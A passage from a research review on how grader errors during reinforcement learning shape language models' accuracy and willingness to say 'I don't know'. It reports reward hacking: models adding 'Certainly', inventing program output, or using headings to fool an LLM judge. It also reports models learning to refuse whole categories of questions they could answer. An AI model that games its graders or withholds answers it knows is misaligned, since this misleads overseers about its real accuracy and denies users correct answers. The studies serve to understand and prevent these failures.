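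Yang and colleagues' result that the division removes the effect of the penalty's size also holds beyond groups with no right answers. Bottman and Oblomkov cite *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which proves it for groups with few attempts. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and one gives an answer. After the division, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Answering then becomes more likely whenever the chance of acceptance exceeds one half. With an accurate grader, the effective threshold is therefore 0.5. With the lenient grader it would be 0.40, the value of p* at t = 0.5, even if the designer had intended 0.9. An experiment on grader errors and abstention needs to report whether it used the division, because the division alone can move the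 threshold further than the grader does.

### Flipping rewards at random

A larger set of experiments starts with an accurate grader, reverses its verdicts at a known rate, and measures how this noise affects the trained model's accuracy.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO as a process in which the probability w of a wrong answer changes over time according to

dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

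where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the grader's verdicts. The direction depends only on the sign of J. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, only more slowly than under a perfect grader. If J is 0, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over.

To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems, with five runs per setting. The last column of the table adds the break-even confidence each grader would produce at t = 0.5 if the model could also abstain.

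| α | β | J | Accuracy after training | p* at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% | above 1 (never answer) |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | below 0 (always answer) |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% | none (no difference in expected score) |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.2% | answer unless certain to be right |

Accuracy before training was 12.8%, so the results are ordered by J. At J = 0.3, false positives lowered accuracy by 1.4 points more than false negatives did. The theory predicts that false negatives will do more harm late in training, when errors should shrink faster under a grader that never rejects right answers. The runs may have ended too early to show this.

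Other experiments don't support a general rule about which error does more harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of decimal numbers. Qwen3-1.7B lost more when the grader accepted half of all wrong answers at random (3.4 points) than when it rejected half of all right answers (1.5 points). OLMo3-7B lost more from the rejected right answers (13.5 points) than from the accepted wrong ones (6.1 points).

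In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, they reversed the test results of all 16 replies to a question at once. The average score late in training was within 1 point of the 89.0% reached without errors at flip rates up to 20%, and 2.0 points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty; at 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The best score in each run was on average 8 points lower at a 40% flip rate and 30 points lower at 50%.

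In GRPO, reversing every grade in a group negates every advantage, so a flip rate of ε leaves an average learning signal of 1 − 2ε times the original. This factor is J, and it is positive for flip rates below 50%. Errors that hit replies separately can also scramble the order within a group, and they did more damage. At a rate of 10%, reversing the grades of individual replies lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 89.1%.

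Tolerance of grader errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report that in an experiment by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4.

### Why tolerance in accuracy says little about abstention

Of the experiments described so far, only the GSM8K runs let the model say "I don't know", and the researchers added no errors to the grading in those runs. Rad and colleagues, Plesner and colleagues, and Egashira and colleagues offered no abstention option, so they did not measure how grading errors move the abstention threshold. The next section covers runs that come closer to measuring this, including some in which researchers set the verdicts on twelve questions by hand.

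A model that cannot abstain only has to learn which of its answers are better than others, and random grader errors preserve that order on average as long as J is positive. α cancels when a group contains only answers, but not when it also contains abstentions, so the choice to abstain depends on how often the grader accepts answers.

The two graders with J = 0.3 in the table above produced models whose accuracy differed by 1.4 points, but they would have created opposite incentives if abstaining had earned half a point. The grader with only false negatives would have accepted at most 30% of answers to any question, so always abstaining would have given the highest expected score. The grader with only false positives would have accepted at least 70%, so guessing would always have given a higher expected score than abstaining.

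The same applies to the 30% flips that lowered the score of Plesner and colleagues' model by about 2 points. With α = β = 0.30, the break-even confidence stays at 0.5 for t = 0.5. But the grader accepts between 30% and 70% of answers, depending on how often they are right, so the model does better to always abstain at t = 0.75 and always answer at t = 0.25.

Plesner and colleagues also tried different rates for false positives and false negatives, but they warn against using the results to compare the two errors. For each group of replies, the program randomly decided whether to turn every passed test into a failure and, separately, whether to turn every failed test into a pass. If it made only one of these changes, all replies received the same score and the model learned nothing from the group. If it made both, the scores were reversed. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probability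 of any of these outcomes, so the design can't show which error is worse.

Adding abstentions would remove this symmetry. When every attempt in a group fails, abstentions score above the group average and become more likely. When every attempt passes, they become less likely. The experiment included one fixed payoff, a penalty of 0.25 points for replies without a code block, which the flips did not change. But this payoff was lower than any test score, so a reply with a code block was better whatever the verdict. A fixed payoff must lie between the scores for wrong and right answers to create a threshold that noise can move.

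### Random and exploitable errors

Egashira and colleagues call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or the reply. A model can learn to produce or avoid the features that cause systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The table compares the two kinds of error on the decimal sums.

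| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
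| Accepts any reply containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With "Certainly", the models put the word before mostly sound arithmetic and stopped improving once nearly every reply earned full marks. With "python", they wrote out a program and made up its output, which destroyed the skill they had started with.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how often each trigger appeared before training and whether replies containing it were better than average under correct grading. They then repeated the experiment with short phrases as triggers. Replies containing "reason step by" were worse than average by about the same amount as those containing "let me verify". "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of replies, and training with it as the trigger drove accuracy down to 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and the model reached 89% accuracy without adopting the phrase.

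The grader's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A grader that accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted both kinds, but the models trained with it were worse.

A trigger that always works makes q equal to 1, so answering beats abstaining at every t below 1. Triggers that work only sometimes could also matter more when models can abstain. When "python" worked only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and trained almost normally, because solving the sum earned more reward. If a model can't solve a question, its alternative to using the trigger is to abstain. At t = 0.4, a made-up answer containing the trigger would have a 50% chance of acceptance, so it would earn more on average than "I don't know". This case follows from the payoff rule, but the experiment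 did not include it.

Systematic false negatives could also do more harm when abstaining earns a positive payoff. In the most extreme test, the grader rejected every right answer written in English, and at first nearly all right answers were in English. Both models eventually improved because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to add repeated words that confused the language detector. If abstaining had earned a positive payoff, "I don't know" would have scored higher than almost every early attempt. The models could then have stopped attempting answers before either found a way around the error, as in the GSM8K runs that collapsed.

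## 814 training runs that compare graders on closed-book questions

Yue and Vance combined grading errors with a payoff for "I don't know" in the same training runs. They trained two models to answer factual questions from memory, kept the payoffs the same in nearly all of their 814 runs, and varied the grader.

### How the runs worked

The two models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Qwen and Llama below). The payoffs were 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for an error, so t was 0.5. The questions came from three public sets: TriviaQA, PopQA (facts such as capitals and film directors) and NQ-open (real search queries). On each set, a model was usually trained on 750 questions and then tested on 718 or 750 new ones. Each training question came up about five times, and the model generated eight replies each time.

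The runs used GRPO with division by the group's standard deviation. This division can move the threshold, but here the threshold stays at an acceptance probability of 0.5 because a right answer scores as far above abstaining as a wrong one scores below it. A KL penalty for moving away from the original word probabilities kept the models close to their behaviour before training.

The answer key was a string match. Five small open models served as reference-free judges. Each estimated the probability that an answer was correct and accepted the answer if this probability exceeded a cut-off. Yue and Vance ran four of the judges at the default cut-off of 0.5 and at higher cut-offs chosen so that the judge accepted as many answers as the key, or only 50% or 35% of them.

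To measure the true score, they counted an answer as right if the key accepted it or if Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown the reference, judged it right. Crowd workers who did not see these verdicts were able to settle 189 cases, and they agreed with the verdicts on 93.1% of them.

### Lenient judges

At its default cut-off on PopQA, the judge Qwen3.5 accepted 70% of Qwen's answers and 80% of Llama's, including 33% of Qwen's wrong answers and 49% of Llama's. The table shows the break-even confidence p*, calculated from each judge's error rates, alongside the trained models' behaviour on new PopQA questions.

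| Grader | Qwen: p* | Qwen: abstains | Qwen: wrong per 100 | Llama: p* | Llama: abstains | Llama: wrong per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0.52–0.57 | 38% | 10 | 0.52–0.57 | 10% | 11 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.45 | 22% | 17 | 0.49 | 10% | 12 |
| Gemma-4 | 0.46 | 13% | 27 | 0.43 | 4% | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.30 | 7% | 31 | 0.03 | 1% | 18 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.23 | 5% | 32 | below 0 | 1% | 17 |

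The range for the key assumes that it accepts almost no wrong answers and rejects 4% to 13% of right ones, as it did on PopQA and TriviaQA. Models abstained less under judges with a low p*, as the theory predicts, but abstention rates did not always track p* closely. Qwen had nearly the same p* under OLMo-2 and Gemma-4 but abstained at quite different rates.

A more direct test used a grader that made random errors at the same rates as the Qwen3.5 judge. On new questions, the abstention rates of models trained with the two graders differed by only 0.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.5 to 0.8). Which answers the lenient Qwen3.5 judge misgraded therefore had little effect on the overall abstention rate.

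Over-answering lowered Llama's true score only slightly on these questions, which concern well-known subjects. The score was 81.7 points per 100 questions after training with the Qwen3.5 judge, 83.7 after training with the key and 80.7 before training. Over-answering lowered the score much more on 2,569 other PopQA questions, mostly about obscure subjects. Llama scored 31.1 on those with the judge and 48.6 with the key, compared with 32.6 before training.

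Raising the payoff for "I don't know" to 0.85 did not solve the problem. These runs left out the division by the standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of the payoff's size. Under the Qwen3.5 judge, Qwen abstained on 17% of new questions, compared with 38% under the key, and gave twice as many wrong answers. The average error rates would have predicted similar abstention, since they put p* at 0.91 under the judge and between 0.89 and 0.98 under the key.

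This is probably because the judge gives the same answer the same verdict every time, so a wrong answer that it always accepts gets a higher reward than abstaining whenever the abstention reward is below 1. Each condition had only one or two runs, but Llama showed the same pattern.

### Strict judges

The alternative was to make the judge stricter by raising its cut-off. The table shows how doing this with the Qwen3.5 judge on PopQA affected Llama. The last two columns cover questions about capitals of former states. Llama knew the answers to twelve training questions of this kind and to 187 questions in a separate test.

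| Grader | α | β | p* | Abstains | Wrong per 100 | True score | Training answers rejected, of 12 | Known test capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | – | – | 0.52–0.57 | 10% | 11 | 83.7 | 0 | 2% |
| Judge, default | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 1% | 18 | 81.7 | 2 | 0% |
| Judge, accepts as many as the key | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 26% | 6 | 81.0 | 6 | 42% |
| Judge, accepts 50% | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 48% | 2 | 74.3 | 8 | 88% |
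| Judge, accepts 35% | 0.02 | 0.56 | above 1 | 61% | 0.4 | 69.0 | 11 | 98% |

Stricter judging nearly eliminated wrong answers, but Llama abstained on so many questions it could answer that its score fell. Much of this follows from accepting so few answers. About 83% of Llama's answers to the training questions were right, so any grader that accepts only 35% of answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones.

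At the strictest cut-off, the average β puts p* above 1, yet Llama still answered 39% of questions. β varied widely between questions because the judge reliably accepted some right answers but never accepted others, and training kept the model answering where acceptance was likely. When Yue and Vance had the key reject right answers at random, independently for each reply, the model had no such pattern to learn. In 17 of those 91 runs, it came to refuse nearly everything. A payoff formula without fitted constants also did not explain the differences between the judges at the strictest cut-off.

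### The lost capitals

Yue and Vance noticed in the training data that judges often rejected right answers about former states. They then wrote a test covering 270 former and 65 present-day states. After training with the strictest Qwen3.5 judge, Llama refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, but only 1% of the present-day ones. Qwen, whose judge had rejected all twelve training answers, refused to name 82% of the former-state capitals and 4% of the present-day ones.

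Strictness alone explains part of this. When the key rejected answers at random and models abstained about as often overall, Llama refused 54% of the questions about former-state capitals and Qwen refused 18%. The refusals also extended beyond former states. On an earlier test about little-known present-day places, Llama refused 80% of the questions about capitals it knew and Qwen refused 61%.

Llama's refusals were more uniform than its judge's rejections. The judge would have rejected 87% of the right answers on the former-state test, but Llama also refused 95% of the questions whose right answers the judge would have accepted. With a more lenient OLMo-2 judge that rejected 44%, Llama refused 7%. This resembles the payoff rule applied to a whole category, where answering is better than refusing if the judge accepts more than half of the answers. The fit was not exact, because at the cut-off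 that matched the key's acceptance rate, the Qwen3.5 judge rejected 30% of these answers but Llama refused 42% on average, with single runs ranging from 10% to 68%.

Llama could still name most of the capitals it had refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words that begin a refusal, 94% of the answers Llama gave in place of its 1,103 refusals were right. The Qwen3.5 judge could also answer many of the questions it had misgraded. When Yue and Vance gave it the TriviaQA questions, it correctly answered 67% of those on which it had rejected a right answer from Llama.

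### Twelve verdicts set by hand

To find out whether the twelve verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list. The list copied the judge's rejections at the cut-off that matched the key and accepted 38% of wrong answers at random. In one version it accepted all twelve of the former-state answers, and in the other it rejected them all. Three Llama runs with each version gave these results:

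| | Twelve accepted | Twelve rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Former-state capitals refused | 5% (runs: 0%, 1%, 13%) | 90% (runs: 79%, 93%, 100%) |
| Present-day capitals refused | 0% | 2% |
| Abstention on new PopQA questions | 8% | 6% |
| Score by the answer key | 74.1 | 71.4 |

The change affected less than 2% of the training questions. This grader rejected about 30% of right answers, so its average p* was just under 0.4 and its errors increased the incentive to answer overall. But for former-state capitals, it accepted none of the right answers the model could give, so abstaining was the better choice at any level of confidence.

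Yue and Vance repeated the test with a stricter list copied from Mistral-Nemo, rejecting none, four, eight or all of the twelve. Llama refused 31%, 85%, 91% and 97% of the former-state capitals, and Qwen refused 15%, 41%, 81% and 76%. Each figure averages two runs. Llama's 31% comes from runs at 9% and 54%, so rejecting none of the twelve did not reliably prevent refusals in this category under a strict grader.

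### Why ordinary measurements miss the loss

Llama's abstention rate did not reveal that the model had stopped answering an entire kind of question. The rate was slightly lower when the grader rejected the twelve answers than when it accepted them. Only 11 of the 750 new PopQA questions asked for a former-state capital that Llama knew, so refusing all of them adds about 1.5 percentage points to the abstention rate, which differences on other questions can easily offset. The score fell by less than 3 points, which was also too little to suggest the change.

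Strict judges mostly shifted refusals from one kind of question to another. Across the three question sets, models trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections at the same overall abstention rate. Accuracy on attempted questions can improve when a model stops answering a category of questions, because refused questions are no longer counted.

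A developer can look for such categories before training by taking the answers the untrained model gives most consistently and counting the judge's rejections by kind of question. Yue and Vance tried this on PopQA and picked out questions of the form "In what country is X?", partly because models had already refused some of them in an earlier test. Of the new questions of this kind that Llama had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 samples, it refused 83% after training with strict judges, 42% after training with equally strict random rejections, and 3% after training with the key.

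The count also ranked question types roughly by how often Llama would refuse them under strict judges, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation was only 0.14 at the cut-off that matched the key, so the count would be a poor predictor of refusals under a more lenient judge.

### A key that rejects right answers

On NQ-open, false negatives occur on every kind of question. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) had already found by manual judging that string matching severely underestimates accuracy on this set, mostly because right answers differ in form from the reference. In Yue and Vance's runs, the key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers. With β = 0.38 and no false positives, p* is 0.5/0.62, or about 0.81. Even an answer certain to be right earns on average only 0.12 points more than "I don't know".

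Llama trained with this key abstained on 70% of new questions and scored 59.8, down from 61.1 before training. The theory predicts this direction, but the key's errors may explain only part of the abstention, because Llama also abstained on 62% with the reference-free grader described below.

Four of the six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. The reported scores imply that about 40% of the untrained model's answers on these questions were right, but the key accepted only about 26%. Since abstaining earned half a point, answering every question would have scored lower than always abstaining even under perfect grading, and the key's errors widened the gap.

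This doesn't explain why a model would also stop answering the questions it usually gets right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that if answering loses reward on average, and the same parameters control the choice on every question, training lowers the tendency to answer all of them. A KL penalty should pull the model back towards its old behaviour, but as answers become rare, this pull weakens by the same factor as the reward's influence. The paper's proof covers simplified models, and its experiments reproduce the collapse in answering in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

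One Qwen run with a reference-based judge also collapsed on NQ-open, so string matching may not be the only cause. The collapsed models were also less accurate when they couldn't refuse. When Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know", the four key-trained models were right on 4% of new questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

### Which errors spread to new questions

Models trained with lenient judges also learned specific wrong answers, but only for the training questions. In one experiment, the grader rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. Yue and Vance looked at wrong answers that the untrained model gave in 2 to 7 of 32 samples. When the grader rewarded such an answer on a training question, that answer became Qwen's final answer in 26.0% of cases and Llama's in 20.7%. Without the reward, this happened in 0.5% of cases. On new questions, the reward made no difference.

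Yue and Vance compared several errors by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A ratio of 1 means the whole effect carried over.

| Error in the grader | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen arbitrarily | 0.01 |
| Rejects right answers on an arbitrary half of each question type | 0.04 |
| Accepts the wrong answers that one judge accepts | 0.09 |
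| Rejects the right answers that a strict judge rejects | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepts most wrong answers of five words or more | 0.67 |
| Rejects most right answers on eight question types | 0.77–0.87 |

The effect of a grading error depended more on whether it followed a pattern the model could recognise than on whether it was a false positive or a false negative. If a judge accepts "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the model learns nothing about what to answer for Canada. But if the judge rejects right answers about several former states, it rewards "I don't know" on questions about former states, and the model can apply that response to new questions of the same kind. False positives can also carry over to new questions when the accepted answers share a general form, such as being long.

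Judges' false negatives were more likely than their false positives to cluster on particular questions. At the strictest cut-off, the correlation between verdicts on different answers to the same question was 0.53 for false negatives and 0.22 for false positives. A strict judge often rejects any answer to certain questions, and the model can recognise those questions before it answers. But a direct test found no clear evidence that false negatives spread more because they are easier to predict.

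Repetition also raised the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, by 12 percentage points on the second visit to a question and by 24 to 28 points by the fifth. The models therefore needed repeated rewards to memorise a wrong answer, but they learned to refuse what the judge doubted even when each training question appeared only once.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found a related pattern in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, which measured how grading errors change a model's training updates on mathematics. At typical batch sizes, a question's own reward caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions in the batch caused the rest. Errors specific to single questions therefore largely cancel, while errors that follow a shared rule add up. The average update kept its direction when they reversed 20% of the verdicts at random, but its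 similarity to the correct update fell to 0.29 (where 1 means the same direction) when they selected the same share by reply length.

Their models could not abstain. When a model can abstain, even scattered errors affect the same reply, because "I don't know" can answer any question. Each right answer the grader rejects makes that reply more attractive, and each wrong answer it accepts makes it less attractive. This would explain why the random rejections and the NQ-open key produced general refusal even though no single kind of question stood out.

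Egashira and colleagues trained models on decimal sums without letting them abstain, and systematic false negatives mostly just delayed learning. Here, the half point for "I don't know" reduced the models' incentive to keep attempting answers.

### Five judges and stronger graders

A majority vote of the five judges did not help at the strictest setting. Yue and Vance adjusted the judges' cut-offs so that the majority accepted 35% of answers. The panel separated right answers from wrong ones better than its members did individually, but it still rejected eleven of the twelve former-state answers for Qwen and ten for Llama. Models trained on its verdicts refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they knew. The judges' errors overlapped too much for voting to remove them. Of the right answers that a given judge rejected, at least two of the other three judges also rejected between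 61% and 88%.

A more lenient panel might do better. If its cut-off had been set to accept as many wrong answers as single judges do when they accept half of all answers, the panel would have rejected two of the twelve for Qwen and four for Llama, while single judges rejected four to eight. Yue and Vance did not train a model with that panel.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, judging without a reference answer, caused no refusals to name known capitals in six runs. A Qwen3.5 judge with the reference answer also preserved answers about known capitals at its default cut-off. When Yue and Vance made this judge accept only 35% of answers, its rejections also spread to new questions, so a reference answer offers limited protection against an overly strict cut-off.

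The stronger graders' knowledge did little to help the models choose which questions to answer. As a baseline, Yue and Vance took 32 samples from the untrained model on each new question and had it abstain where the samples agreed least, at the same rate as the trained model. Models trained with the key scored 0.8 points below this baseline, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it. The better-informed graders corrected about one more answer per 100 questions than the grader in the next subsection.

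Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, using the same two models, a third model and the same question sources. They compared abstention training with a program that withholds the untrained model's least certain answers. The untrained model had been wrong on about 84% of the questions the trained model left unanswered, and on about 85% of those the best such program withheld. But the training also improved the answers. For every 100 questions answered, it corrected about five more answers than it spoiled. Yue and Vance may have seen so little improvement partly because of their KL penalty.

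### A grader built from the model's own agreement

Yue and Vance also built a grader with no answer key and no judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned points.

Training with this grader worked about as well overall as training with the real key. Scores were 0.2 points lower across both models and all three question sets (95% interval: 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher). None of the grader's 18 runs collapsed, and Qwen and Llama refused to answer only 9% and 11% of the questions about former-state capitals they knew. Models trained with Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher on average, and those trained with the reference-based judge scored 3.1 points higher.

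The method depends on how well agreement reflects accuracy. For Llama on PopQA, an answer was right at least half the time once 8 of the 32 samples agreed, but for Qwen on TriviaQA this took 29. Requiring only 20 for Qwen rewarded many answers that were more likely wrong than right. Qwen abstained on 12% of new questions and scored 3.4 points below the key-trained models. Requiring 27 eliminated this difference. Requiring too much agreement causes over-refusal. When all 32 samples had to agree, Llama refused to name 59% of the former-state capitals it knew.

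Choosing the requirement therefore still takes some labelled questions, and 100 may be too few. For Qwen on TriviaQA, estimates from random samples of 100 mostly ranged from 15 to 31.

Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote rewards on mathematics changed models in nearly the same direction as rewards from a real answer key, although models trained with the key ended up more accurate. They also found that votes taken from the original model worked much worse than votes updated during training. Yue and Vance took all their votes before training and still matched the results of training with the key, perhaps because their models mainly learned when to answer and changed few of their answers.

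### Other models and training settings

Most of the conditions have only two to six runs, and both lost categories come from PopQA. Yue and Vance also ran 446 experiments with three smaller models. They report this comparison for two of those models, in which strict judges' rejections also spread to new questions, but more weakly. They tried to extend the work to open-ended requests, but trained no models on that task because the judges' false rejections did not concentrate on any category.

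The finding that wrong answers do not spread beyond the questions they were trained on depends partly on the KL penalty. Training changed 8% to 17% of a model's answers to new questions with the penalty, and 22% to 94% without it. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge and no penalty, accuracy on new questions fell from 75% to 39%. In another run without the penalty, one of the smaller models answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

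## Training runs in which models exploited a grader's false positives

Random grading errors leave α, the share of wrong answers the grader accepts, fixed throughout training, but exploitable errors make it rise because the model learns to give the kinds of wrong answer that the grader accepts. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment with decimal sums, the grader passed answers within 10% of the true value, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer.

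Once α exceeds t, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining, however little the model knows. If training raised a lenient grader's α from 0.20 to 0.92, a blind guess at t = 0.9 would earn 0.92 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.20 points on average, beating "I don't know" even with a 9-point penalty for rejected answers.

Models do not learn to exploit some repeatable false positives. In Zhang's experiment with faulty programming tests, described by Gupta and Joshi, the tests inflated the training reward, but the amount of wrongly accepted code did not grow over 800 steps. In Yue and Vance's runs, the wrong answers that a judge rewarded remained specific to single questions. α rises when the model can produce the accepted feature on many questions, as it can with a layout or a plausible-looking argument. None of the exploited graders below offered points for abstaining, so their effect on the incentive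 to abstain has to be inferred from the payoff rule and their measured error rates.

### A judge that had the reference answer

One case arose by accident in a project meant to teach models to abstain on unanswerable questions without losing their skill at mathematics and general questions. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 runs, which paired each of four models with each of four mixes of training rewards. For general questions, GPT-4o compared each reply with the reference answer, using the SimpleQA template. A reply graded correct earned 1 point and any other reply, including one graded "not attempted", earned 0, so t was 0 on these questions. Two of the four mixes also rewarded good abstentions, but only on other datasets.

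Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, was trained only on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. Its judged score on SimpleQA, which was not in the training data, stayed near 5% for about 400 steps and then jumped to about 95%. On HotpotQA, the score rose from about 30% to about 95%.

These figures come from the training curve. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the replies right, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. For the untrained model, the two figures were 5.3% and 8.0%, so training had not made the model more accurate. Su reports both 95% and 31.3% but doesn't explain why they differ.

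On the 150-question sample, GPT-4o accepted about 40 of the 140 replies that lacked the reference answer, so α was roughly 29%, compared with 1% for the untrained model. If the model was still no more accurate when the training curve reached 95%, α must have been about 95% too. With a one-point penalty for errors, a blind guess would score worse than "I don't know" if α were 29%, but far better if it were 95%.

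GPT-4o's errors were consistent. When Su had it judge the same SimpleQA replies five times, it accepted 32% to 34% of them each time. The replies had a distinctive layout, with headings, bullet points and bold text. On HotpotQA, 59% of them had headings and 55% had a made-up "Key context" section, compared with at most 22% and 13% in the other runs.

Su tested whether the layout was responsible by having GPT-4o rewrite replies with headings and bullets, keeping the answer the same, and then judging them again. Su repeated the rewriting with a newer OpenAI model.

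| Model that wrote the replies | Questions | Judged right, original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on a mix of rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained on a mix of rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
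| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Rewriting always raised the scores of the two models that had not learned the layout, by 7 to 17 points. It helped the exploiting model in only one of four cases, which is consistent with its replies already having most of what GPT-4o favoured. But both rewriting models contain far more knowledge than a 4-billion-parameter model and may have corrected some answers. Su did not check how many rewritten replies contained the reference answer.

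Su then replaced the long template with a five-line prompt that asks only whether the answer means the same as the reference, and set the judge's randomness to zero. The problem has not come back in many later runs. This is weak evidence for the new prompt, because the old one failed only once in 16 runs. At that rate, the old prompt would have a 28% chance of getting through 20 more runs without a failure.

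### A model that judges its own answers

The judge in Su's project had the reference answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied self-play, in which a model trains on its own verdicts without a reference. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems and judged them. Training then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones, and the model went through this cycle twice. Zhou restricted the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and measured its true accuracy with an answer key not used in training.

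On 1,319 new problems, the share of answers that the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. α rose from 0.65 to 0.91. At t = 0.9, these rates lower the break-even confidence from 0.80 to below 0. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

The newly accepted answers were cleanly structured but had wrong arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than the wrong answers the judge had accepted before. They did not depend on a special layout, so a filter for headings or long replies would miss them.

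Zhou derives a limit on how far a judge can overstate accuracy. If a model's accuracy is A, the judge's pass rate exceeds it by

(1 − A)α − Aβ.

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything (α = 1 and β = 0), where it equals 1 − A, with A being the model's accuracy. The model's accuracy before training was 0.209, so the limit was 0.791, and the gap after training was 0.735. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy was 0.836, so the limit was 0.164, and the gap was 0.086.

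The gap can be small even when the judge gives a poor incentive to abstain. In the run with longer reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after self-play, enough to make every guess worth giving at t = 0.5. The gap was small only because the model gave few wrong answers. The limit also applies to each question separately, where it becomes 1 − p. It is therefore loosest on the questions that a model probably can't answer, which are the ones where it should abstain.

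### Panels of judges

The self-play model had trained only on its own verdicts, but other judges also accepted wrong answers from it. Zhou had several models mark its answers from before and after the first cycle. The table adds the break-even confidence at t = 0.75, calculated from each judge's error rates.

| Judge | α before | α after | p* before | p* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.32 | below 0 |
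| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.46 | below 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.48 | below 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 | below 0 | below 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.00 | above 1 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama | 0.44 | 0.55 | 1.00 | above 1 |

The panel accepted an answer only if all three members did, yet after training it still passed 55% of the wrong answers (65% on average over three repeats of the experiment). Its members all responded to how plausible an answer looked. Of the 255 wrong answers that all three newly accepted, 117 were on questions where none of them had accepted the model's earlier answer.

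The panel also rejected more than a third of right answers by the end. With a three-point penalty for errors (t = 0.75), a model facing this panel would do best never to answer. With a one-point penalty, it would do best always to answer, because the panel accepts more than half of wrong answers. Requiring unanimity therefore didn't make the model's best choice depend on how likely its answer was to be right under either penalty.

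Using the panel as the training reward increased the share of wrong answers that all three members accepted, from 41% to 73%. A 14-billion-parameter judge that was not used in the training also accepted wrong answers more often, with its α rising from 0.56 to 0.85.

### Judges that commit to an answer first

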